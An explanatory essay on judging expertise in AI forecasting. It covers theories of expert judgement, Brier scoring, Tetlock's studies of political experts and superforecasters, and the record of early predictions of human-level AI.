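# Who counts as an expert on the future of AI

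## What an expert has that a scholar may lack

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and how the world will change as a result. Governments, investors and people choosing a career plan around such forecasts. The forecasts come from computer scientists who publish research on AI, heads of the companies that build it, economists, people who forecast regularly, and a few writers who have thought about the subject for decades. News reports tend to call all of these people experts.

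"Expert" can mean someone who knows a lot about a subject or someone whose judgement in it has been tested. A chess master has played thousands of games, each of which ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and a stranger can use the resulting rating to gauge how well the master judges a position. A historian of chess may be able to name the winner of every major tournament since 1851 and still play poorly. A bookmaker and a sociologist of gambling differ in the same way. A bookmaker who sets bad odds loses money the same day, while the sociologist can write an excellent book on the betting trade without ever setting odds.

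An expert is someone with deep practice at a kind of judgement and a record showing that those judgements are good. A scholar is someone who has studied a subject in depth over a long time, whether or not anyone has tested their predictions about it. One person can be both, and for many purposes the scholar is the better person to ask. A chess historian, for example, can probably explain why an opening fell out of fashion better than a chess master can. But people go wrong when they treat a scholar's knowledge as sufficient reason to believe the scholar's forecasts. Studies of forecasting also use the label "domain expert" for a person with credentials in the field a question is about, which doesn't imply any skill at forecasting.

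The philosopher Alvin Goldman drew a similar distinction in *Experts* (2001), between strong and weak senses of the word. He separated a field's primary questions, which its researchers want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense has an unusually large stock of true beliefs about both and can use it to answer new questions. An expert in the weak sense needs a thorough command of only the secondary questions. Two people can therefore both be weak experts even if they hold opposite views on the primary questions and one of them is largely wrong. A scholar is close to this weak expert. Psychologists who measure skill focus instead on performance. *Domain General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) defines expertise as a person's objective level of performance,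 which in chess means the quality of the moves a player chooses.

### Five groups and no authority

The public would most like an expert who could forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours looked for one and concluded, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that nobody can tell a layperson when AGI will arrive, and that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". It compared five groups by the year before which each saw a 25% chance of AGI.

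| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 | They see the next systems first | They gain from hype, and have been too optimistic before |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | They understand the technology | They lack forecasting expertise and gave inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, February 2026 | 2029 | Its pooled forecasts do well on near-term events | Its forecasters seem unusually interested in AI |
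| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 or 2048 | They are skilled at near-term forecasting | They know less about AI, and answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, 2023 | about 2029 | They have an extremely good record and know more about AI | Their interest in AI is itself a selection effect |

Superforecasters are people whom researchers chose for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions.

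The dates do not all refer to the same event. The company leaders left their term unclear. The researchers were asked about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last three groups used a four-part definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict because robots lag behind other AI, and too lax because a system could meet it without being able to work independently for long or produce a new scientific insight.

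The two right-hand columns matter more than the dates. The first two groups know the technology but have no demonstrated forecasting skill. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at thinking about trends across the whole field. The other three groups earned their reputation on different questions, about elections and economies in the near future. 80,000 Hours puts some weight on every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though one that many informed people doubt. That may be a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but averaging the five groups' views doesn't make up for the practice each group lacks.

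### When practice produces good judgement

In 1993, Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer proposed the best-known account of how people become good at things. They attributed most differences in performance to accumulated "deliberate practice", meaning effortful work on particular weaknesses, with correction along the way. Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) describe this as the dominant theory of expertise since then. They note that Ericsson and his colleagues also made a more controversial claim, that talent plays no direct role except for height and body size.

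Whatever role talent plays, practice improves judgement when learners find out which of their judgements were wrong. A chess player finds out within hours, but someone who predicts the state of the world in thirty years may retire before finding out. Making such predictions for thirty years gives a person experience, but it is not practice in Ericsson's sense.

The psychologist James Shanteau shifted attention from the expert to the task. Decision researchers had found experts biased and unreliable, while cognitive scientists had found them superior to novices in nearly every way. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, proposed that both groups were right about the people they had studied, because decision researchers had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology and cognitive scientists at fields such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on domain knowledge, psychological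 traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

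The task characteristics that he associated with each outcome run roughly as follows.

| Favours good performance | Favours poor performance |
|---|---|
| The thing to judge stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions concern objects | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | They disagree |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
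| The task repeats | Each case is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later applied this list to predictions of human-level AI. A field can move from right to left on the list as its methods improve, so a task's place on it is not permanent.

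In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The first is an environment of high validity, meaning one with stable relationships between the cues a person can notice and the events that follow. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through prolonged practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman and Klein were surprised to agree on most points, because they came from opposing traditions. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, and Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition.

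Nurses in neonatal intensive care satisfy both conditions. Some of them could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests did, and researchers who went through past cases with them in detail found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasts fail it too, based on Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

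Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain after learning this. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals may be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to judge whether its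 shares are cheap, and neither the analyst nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends. In *Reducing Analytic Error*, Rob Johnston finds the same unevenness among intelligence analysts. He reports that specialists are better than novices at recognising patterns and solving problems, but that their narrow specialism makes their forecasts unreliable.

All this applies only partly to AI, because Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, the answer that comes to mind unbidden, while a careful forecast of AI is mostly slow work with data and arguments. They also allow that a statistical rule can be useful in an environment too irregular for intuition. But slow reasoning needs correction too, and Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus across the once-divided research field that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions. *The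 Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), a study of weather forecasters, suggests that the conditions can matter more than the individual. Accuracy differed far more between tasks, such as forecasting temperature and forecasting rain, than between forecasters.

### Three tasks for an AI forecaster

Suppose someone wants to predict next year's best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Scores are somewhat predictable because they tend to follow trends, and a forecaster can look up past results, spending on new systems and the time between releases. The forecaster can check each prediction within a year. One benchmark allows only ten of these yearly predictions in a decade, but a forecaster can follow dozens of benchmarks at once. Those dozens provide less practice than their number suggests, because the same few AI systems set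 the top score on many of them, so a forecaster who doesn't anticipate one unusually strong system will be wrong on most of them in the same month. Even so, a person could become an expert at this task through practice.

Forecasters get almost no practice at predicting when AGI will arrive. It will arrive at most once, and by then it will be too late to learn from a mistaken forecast. People also disagree about what would count as AGI. Waiting does provide a little evidence about who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by a certain year and another gives it 5%. If the year passes without AGI, the evidence favours the second forecaster by about 1.27 to 1, because the second had assigned that outcome 95% and the first 75%. If AGI does arrive by then, the evidence favours the first by 5 to 1. Every year so far has passed without AGI, and each such year does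 little to distinguish a good forecaster of AGI from a bad one.

A forecaster's record on near-term questions, such as benchmark scores, gives some reason to trust their longer-term forecasts. But that trust assumes that skill at extrapolating one year ahead transfers to judging a system unlike any that exists, and fractionated expertise should make people wary of such assumptions.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society raise a different difficulty. Many of the outcomes can be measured, such as the employment rate, but the statistics do not show how much of a change came from AI and how much from interest rates, a trade dispute or an ageing population. Forecasters therefore get slow and ambiguous feedback. The feedback can also mislead in the opposite way to the typhoid case. If a warning persuades a government to act and the harm then does not occur, the person who gave the best advice appears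 to have been wrong. Labour economists have practice in untangling such causes after the fact, but how much of that skill carries over to forecasting is an open question.

"Expert on AI" is too broad a label to settle whom to believe. A person may have earned trust for predicting AI systems' scores a year ahead, but not for predicting the decade in which machines will be able to do most jobs.

### Why "mostly correct" is too weak a test

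A forecaster can be right most of the time without showing good judgement. For example, two forecasters might assess 100 possible events, of which 5 will happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 0% chance. Forecaster B gives 40% to the five that will happen and 2% to each of the others. If a forecast counts as right when it puts more than half of the probability on what occurred, A and B are both right 95 times out of 100. But only B's forecasts are useful, because they pick out the events worth preparing for.

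The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave event $i$, and $o_i$ is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecaster A is off by 1 on five events and exactly right on the other 95, for a score of 5 ÷ 100, or 0.050. Forecaster B is off by 0.6 on five events and by 0.02 on the other 95. The squared errors add up to 1.8 + 0.038, for a score of 0.018.

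A's score of 0.050 is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knew only that about one in twenty such events happens, and so forecast 5% every time, would have done better, with a score of 0.0475. This is a baseline forecast, a prediction from a simple rule that a skilled forecaster ought to beat.

| | Given to the 5 that happen | Given to the 95 that do not | "Right" out of 100 | Brier score |
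|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0% | 0% | 95 | 0.050 |
| Baseline | 5% | 5% | 95 | 0.0475 |
| Forecaster B | 40% | 2% | 95 | 0.018 |

Forecasting skill is how much more accurate a forecaster is than the baseline on the same questions. B's error is about 61% lower than the baseline's. A's error is slightly higher than the baseline's, even though A was right 95% of the time.

People also often ask for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In the example, the baseline is perfectly calibrated because it gives every event a 5% chance and 5% of them happen. B is badly calibrated because everything B called 40% likely came true. Most people would still rather have B's advice, because B, unlike the baseline, can tell which events are more likely. Good forecasters need both this ability and calibration, and a report that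 someone is "well calibrated" covers only calibration.

Whether a forecaster looks skilled can depend on the baseline. AI systems have been improving, so a forecaster who predicts only that scores will rise can beat a rule of "no change" year after year. A rule of "the trend continues" is harder to beat. Simple rules often match or outperform professionals. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The weather forecasters of 1997 were highly accurate and beat an operational forecasting model, but a linear regression, a simple statistical formula, did about as well as the forecasters.

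Experts' predictions can also be compared with those of non-experts. *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better* (Pope, 2017) describes an online experiment in which people pressed two keys as fast as they could under various incentives. Pope and his colleagues asked 208 academics who study decision-making to predict which incentives would produce the most effort, and asked several hundred students and other non-experts the same question. The academics predicted fairly well, but by several measures they did no better than the others. Without that comparison, their results would have looked like a success for expertise.

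The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which matters for AI. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, and it does not happen, their scores differ by less than 0.0001. Yet they would give a government very different advice, and no ordinary number of scored questions will show which of them was closer to the truth.

### Judging people in a field without a record

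People without a track record can still deserve a hearing, especially in a new field. Nobody has watched AGI arrive several times over, and a rule that only people with a record deserve a hearing would have silenced the first doctors to describe any new disease. A missing record is not evidence of bad judgement, and a decision may have to rest on the opinions of people without one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% do not, which a passenger should not board on the grounds that there is no consensus. But the judgement of someone without a record is still untested, so a layperson needs some other way to decide how much to trust each expert.

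Goldman's paper lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when apparent experts disagree: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including those reflected in a degree or a post), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually cannot check an argument's technical premises. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how a debate goes, for example when one side answers every point and the other answers none, though he warns that a polished debater can create the same impression. Credentials are easier to check, but they certify mastery of a field's methods. A doctorate in machine learning shows that the holder can do machine learning research, but earning one does not involve a test of forecasting.

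Counting the experts who hold a view can mislead, because people copy one another. Suppose a scientist would come to believe a hypothesis with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Hearing that she believes it should double the odds a listener gives it. A second scientist who is equally reliable and worked independently doubles them again. If he repeats whatever the first believes, his agreement adds nothing, and neither would the agreement of a hundred others like him. Goldman argues that an extra opinion counts only if its holder would be more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when that expert is wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, grants that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and considers one assumption in his formal proof illegitimate. The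 dispute matters for AI forecasts because AI forecasters read each other closely, so five similar dates from five people might be five pieces of evidence or not many more than one.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies that drug companies had paid for. There is the same reason to give less weight to the head of an AI company who announces that AGI is near while raising money to build it. But an interest does not make a claim false, and in this case the people with the strongest interest also have the best access to unreleased systems.

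Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves. It also doubts that they can reliably reach a better-justified view by assessing the people on each side.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence, and his reason applies rather well to AI. Only an astronomer can say today whether the sun will be in eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer and look up who predicted it. Many claims about AI are similar. Few people can judge today whether a system will pass a particular test by the end of next year, but the answer will be public afterwards, provided that the forecaster named the test and the date and gave a probability.

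## Political experts and superforecasters tested against events

People who say that experts can't predict the future are often repeating secondhand accounts of one study. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for forecasts in the mid-1980s and continued for almost 20 years. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

The 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Beware Expert Predictions* (2006). They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. They answered questions inside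 and outside their own fields, mostly about the next one to five years. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, gives a total of about 29,000 predictions, while a review of his later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361. The second figure is nearly three times the first, probably because it counts the probability for each outcome separately.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. He then compared them with several rivals, including an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which would hit each outcome equally often and so give each a probability of one third. Collins describes the results roughly as follows.

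| Rival | How the experts did against it |
|---|---|
| Equal odds on every outcome (the "chimp") | Slightly better |
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| A rule that the recent past will continue | Worse |
| Statistical time-series models | Much worse |

The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. He called this his book's major finding (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

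### What the chimpanzee comparison means

The popular version of the study is harsher than its results. Introducing an interview with Tetlock, the journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote that a dart-throwing chimp "would have beaten the vast majority of professionals". But in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the book did not show that they forecast no better than a chimp. The book did show that the experts had trouble beating base rates (how often such events usually happen) for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

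A forecaster can know something useful and still score close to the chimp. Suppose an analyst always gives one of three outcomes a 90% chance and the other two 5% each, and her favourite happens 60% of the time. She picks the right outcome nearly twice as often as a random guesser would. But her Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, is 0.232, slightly worse than the 0.222 she would get by giving each outcome one third. If she had said 60%, 20% and 20%, she would have scored 0.187, so she loses to the chimp only because she is overconfident.

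The economist Bryan Caplan, whose objection Collins recounts, thinks the design also made the chimp look too good. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so nobody could lose points for an absurd prediction, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Experts would have looked better on a test that included easy questions. Collins accepts this but thinks the fair comparison is with simple extrapolation, which beat the experts. The only point I would add in Caplan's favour is that the experts were filling in a survey, with no public penalty for careless answers.

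Many readers have also misread the comparison with non-specialists, taking Tetlock's "dilettantes" for interested amateurs. Tetlock used the word for people who forecast outside their own field, but the book defines it only in its last appendix. Gavin Leech checked the book again after publishing Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that the dilettantes were experts with doctorates in neighbouring areas. Together with the undergraduates' dismal scores, this suggests that a good general knowledge of politics helps a great deal and that specialising further adds little. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes a passage in which Tetlock draws much the same conclusion, doubting that distinguished political scientists read emerging situations better than attentive readers of the *New York Times*.

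Politicians have stretched the study further. Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, cited it as a reason to doubt the economists who opposed him. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading". Poor scores on political forecasts do not make it safe to ignore specialists, especially in favor of someone who has never tracked the accuracy of their own forecasts.

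### Foxes and hedgehogs

Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, but years of experience did not. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", after an ancient Greek line about a fox that knows many things and a hedgehog that knows one big thing. His hedgehogs applied one big idea to every subject, and they included free-marketeers, socialists and people who expected environmental collapse. His foxes combined ideas from many sources and distrusted grand theories. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination.

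Part of the difference between foxes and hedgehogs was in how they reacted to surprises. Tetlock asked participants in advance how strongly they would hold a view if events went one way or the other, and used their answers to work out how much they should change their minds. Foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%, according to Collins, and in some exercises hedgehogs changed their views in the wrong direction. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs said that they had nearly been right, that they had made the safer mistake, or that the trend they foresaw needed more time. Foxes still scored better after Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for several of these defences.

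Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked people to assign probabilities to many scenarios in which Canada did or did not break up. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, who could imagine too many ways for things to happen. After the totals were corrected, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Detailed scenarios can therefore make a forecast less accurate even though it seems better supported.

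Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that television producers prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who expects things to stay as they are, which favors hedgehogs. A chapter summary by the investment-research site CXO Advisory reports that forecasters who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. The experts the public hears most often are therefore not representative of experts as a whole.

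### How superforecasters earned the name

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, started a much larger forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. The tournament ran until 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock 2016).

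AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, generally about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, so forecasters could not earn a good score by predicting near-certainties.

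The Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin every year. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit this to finding talented people, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best together, and using new algorithms to combine everyone's forecasts. After the first year, the project placed the top 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters, in elite teams, which then outperformed all the other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

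With thousands of people forecasting, some will finish in the top 2% through luck, and their accuracy should fall back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters instead stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics. That is good evidence of skill, and few of the people whom news reports call experts have comparable evidence.

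It is harder to tell how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from individual ability, because the project changed their working conditions when it selected them. Members of the elite teams shared more news and asked each other more questions than other forecasters did. Mellers et al. (2014) could test some of their methods by assigning forecasters at random, but they could not randomly assign past performance. The results are therefore better evidence for the combined effect of selection and elite teamwork than for the idea that a superforecaster working alone will keep the same advantage. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by 8–12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25–40%, and note that both figures come from short-range forecasts.

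Nobody knows how quickly that advantage shrinks over longer periods. *How feasible is long range forecasting* extrapolates from the project's results and finds them compatible with a fairly slow decline, but most of the questions closed within a year, so the results can't show what happens after ten years.

### Did they beat the specialists?

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat US intelligence analysts, who could read classified material, by 30%. It became public in 2013 through a leak to the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius. People usually support it with an unpublished 2015 analysis by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which Leech and Yagudin examined for their review.

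Goldstein's team compared two ways of combining forecasts. The analysts had used a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event occurs and the price serves as the group's probability. The Good Judgment Project's best method averaged individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result closer to 0 or 1. The analysts' market had an average error score of 0.23, and the project's method scored 0.15, about 35% lower. But when the project's forecasters traded on a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the project's well-known advantage may therefore have come from how it combined forecasts. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, though they replied that several others came within 2%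 of it.

A commenter on the review pointed out that the winning pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin corrected their text, and a representative of Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the analysis had no pool of superforecasters alone. The analysts also chose which questions to answer, so some may have bet outside their specialty, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa betting on the rouble. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well either superforecasters or specialists predict events.

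Leech and Yagudin then looked for every study that compared forecasters with experts, and found surprisingly few. They were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. In the best study comparing them with experts, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of another study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. Other studies had too few experts to form a good group forecast, or their experts had aims other than accuracy. Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters* reaches a similar conclusion from the same small literature, finding that the very best forecasters seem slightly better than domain experts but that forecasters in general do not have a huge advantage.

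Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc replied that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters, so they provided little evidence about them. He also said that the aim should be to combine superforecasters with experts. His first point is fair, but it means those studies cannot show whether specialists match superforecasters or forecast less accurately.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

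Specialists did have a clear advantage on one subject in Tetlock's long-range data. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his main project, he asked small groups to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years away. The last outcomes became known in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would see their borders change or a region break away. They chose these subjects because change is slow and fairly rare, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

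Only 13 people took part in 1988, 4 of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 34 in 1997 included 11 proliferation specialists and 9 specialists in borders and secession, and a person could count as both. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent only about a minute on each country.

| All periods combined | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
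|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| On the right side of 50% | 96% | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |

When the proliferation specialists called something more likely than not, they were wrong half as often as the generalists, so they were not simply raising more alarms. They also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance. This advantage barely shows in the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. On borders, the specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors grew about 2.5 times faster with time than on proliferation.

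Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in how well developed the underlying science is. Building a bomb takes known materials and engineering, while political scientists have no comparably firm account of why borders change. In 1997, one specialist said India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

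The nuclear result deserves some caution. Specialists had to foresee ten events, counting each forecast period separately, but all ten were in those three countries, and five were in Pakistan alone. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, which overstates the strength of evidence drawn from three countries. The specialists still led in a comparison limited to the hardest cases, but that lead covers only one subject in one stretch of history.

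In 1997 the participants also forecast the chance of a nuclear war within ten years. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 5%, and the others gave 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Had one occurred, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 on the Brier scale. This single outcome leaves the true risk uncertain. According to the study, it might have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would have had about a 28% chance of reaching 2022 without a nuclear war.

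Participants also struggled to add up risk over time. If the chance of an event in each period is $f$ and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in $T$ periods is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

If the risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years should give it about 41% over 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or higher gave figures for longer periods that were lower than a constant risk implies. The same mistake could easily distort a forecast of when a new technology will arrive, although the chance of that may not stay constant.

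### What carries over to AI

Tetlock's results don't show whether AI researchers generally forecast AI better than outsiders. That may depend on whether the question is more like those about nuclear proliferation or those about border changes. How much computing power a company can assemble in two years depends on chips, electricity and money, and a specialist's knowledge of those should help. Questions about how voters or governments will respond to AI look more like the border questions. Leech and Yagudin suspected that specialist knowledge would help in forecasting machine learning, and gave a 40% chance that it might be better to recruit competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting than to rely on generalists.

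Superforecasters have shown skill mainly on questions that close within a year and have precedents, such as past clashes in the South China Sea. The arrival of AGI is not that kind of question. Tetlock says that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term, so a forecaster who leans towards the status quo will often do well on elections and treaties. But AI systems have been improving quickly, and the same lean could make a skilled political forecaster too slow to expect the next improvement.

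## Predictions of human-level AI before 2012

In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of the field of AI predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades. The failure of those predictions is a common reason for distrusting AI researchers' forecasts today.

The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for ten men and two months to work out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time. They believed the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing computers.

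The four proposers were as well qualified as anyone. Claude Shannon had developed information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had helped design a widely used IBM computer, Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning, and John McCarthy had studied the mathematics of thought. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found the proposers' plan sensible by the standards of 1955, because computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, and nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence is much harder for a machine. But they judged the proposal "wildly inaccurate", because every task it listed turned out to be far harder than the proposers expected. That verdict may be a little harsh, since almost any progress on one of the problems could count as a significant advance.

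Other forecasts from the period gave a date or a time span. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them, including these four, to their original sources.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | Within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
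| 1960 | Herbert Simon | By about 1980 machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | No machine came close by 1980 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good, mathematician | Machines will design better machines and cause an "explosive development in science" in about 1978 | By 1970 Good had moved his date to about 1994, give or take ten years |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | It was still unsolved in the 1990s |

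Muehlhauser thinks people often exaggerate the hype of this period. In the passage around his 1960 prediction, Simon wrote that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. He may therefore have expected machines that could do any job but would often cost more than a person. That is a weaker claim than the popular version, though it was still wrong.

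The most extreme quotation may be false. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. In the same article, Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, credited it with abilities it did not have, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years.

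### What computer scientists answered when asked

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of AI. Among other things, they were asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. Of the 63 people who answered, 46 (73%) chose 50 years or more.

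Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. The poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people who would have said 35 may have chosen 50. Even so, the median doesn't fit the claim that AI researchers have promised human-level AI in 20 years ever since Dartmouth.

The 17 people who chose 10 or 20 years were wrong, and the 26 who chose more than 50 were right, assuming that no machine had an adult's intelligence by 2022. This is weak evidence of skill, because the respondents answered only one question, with very broad options, and don't seem to have given scorable probabilities. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and offered the poll only as a sample of subjective opinion.

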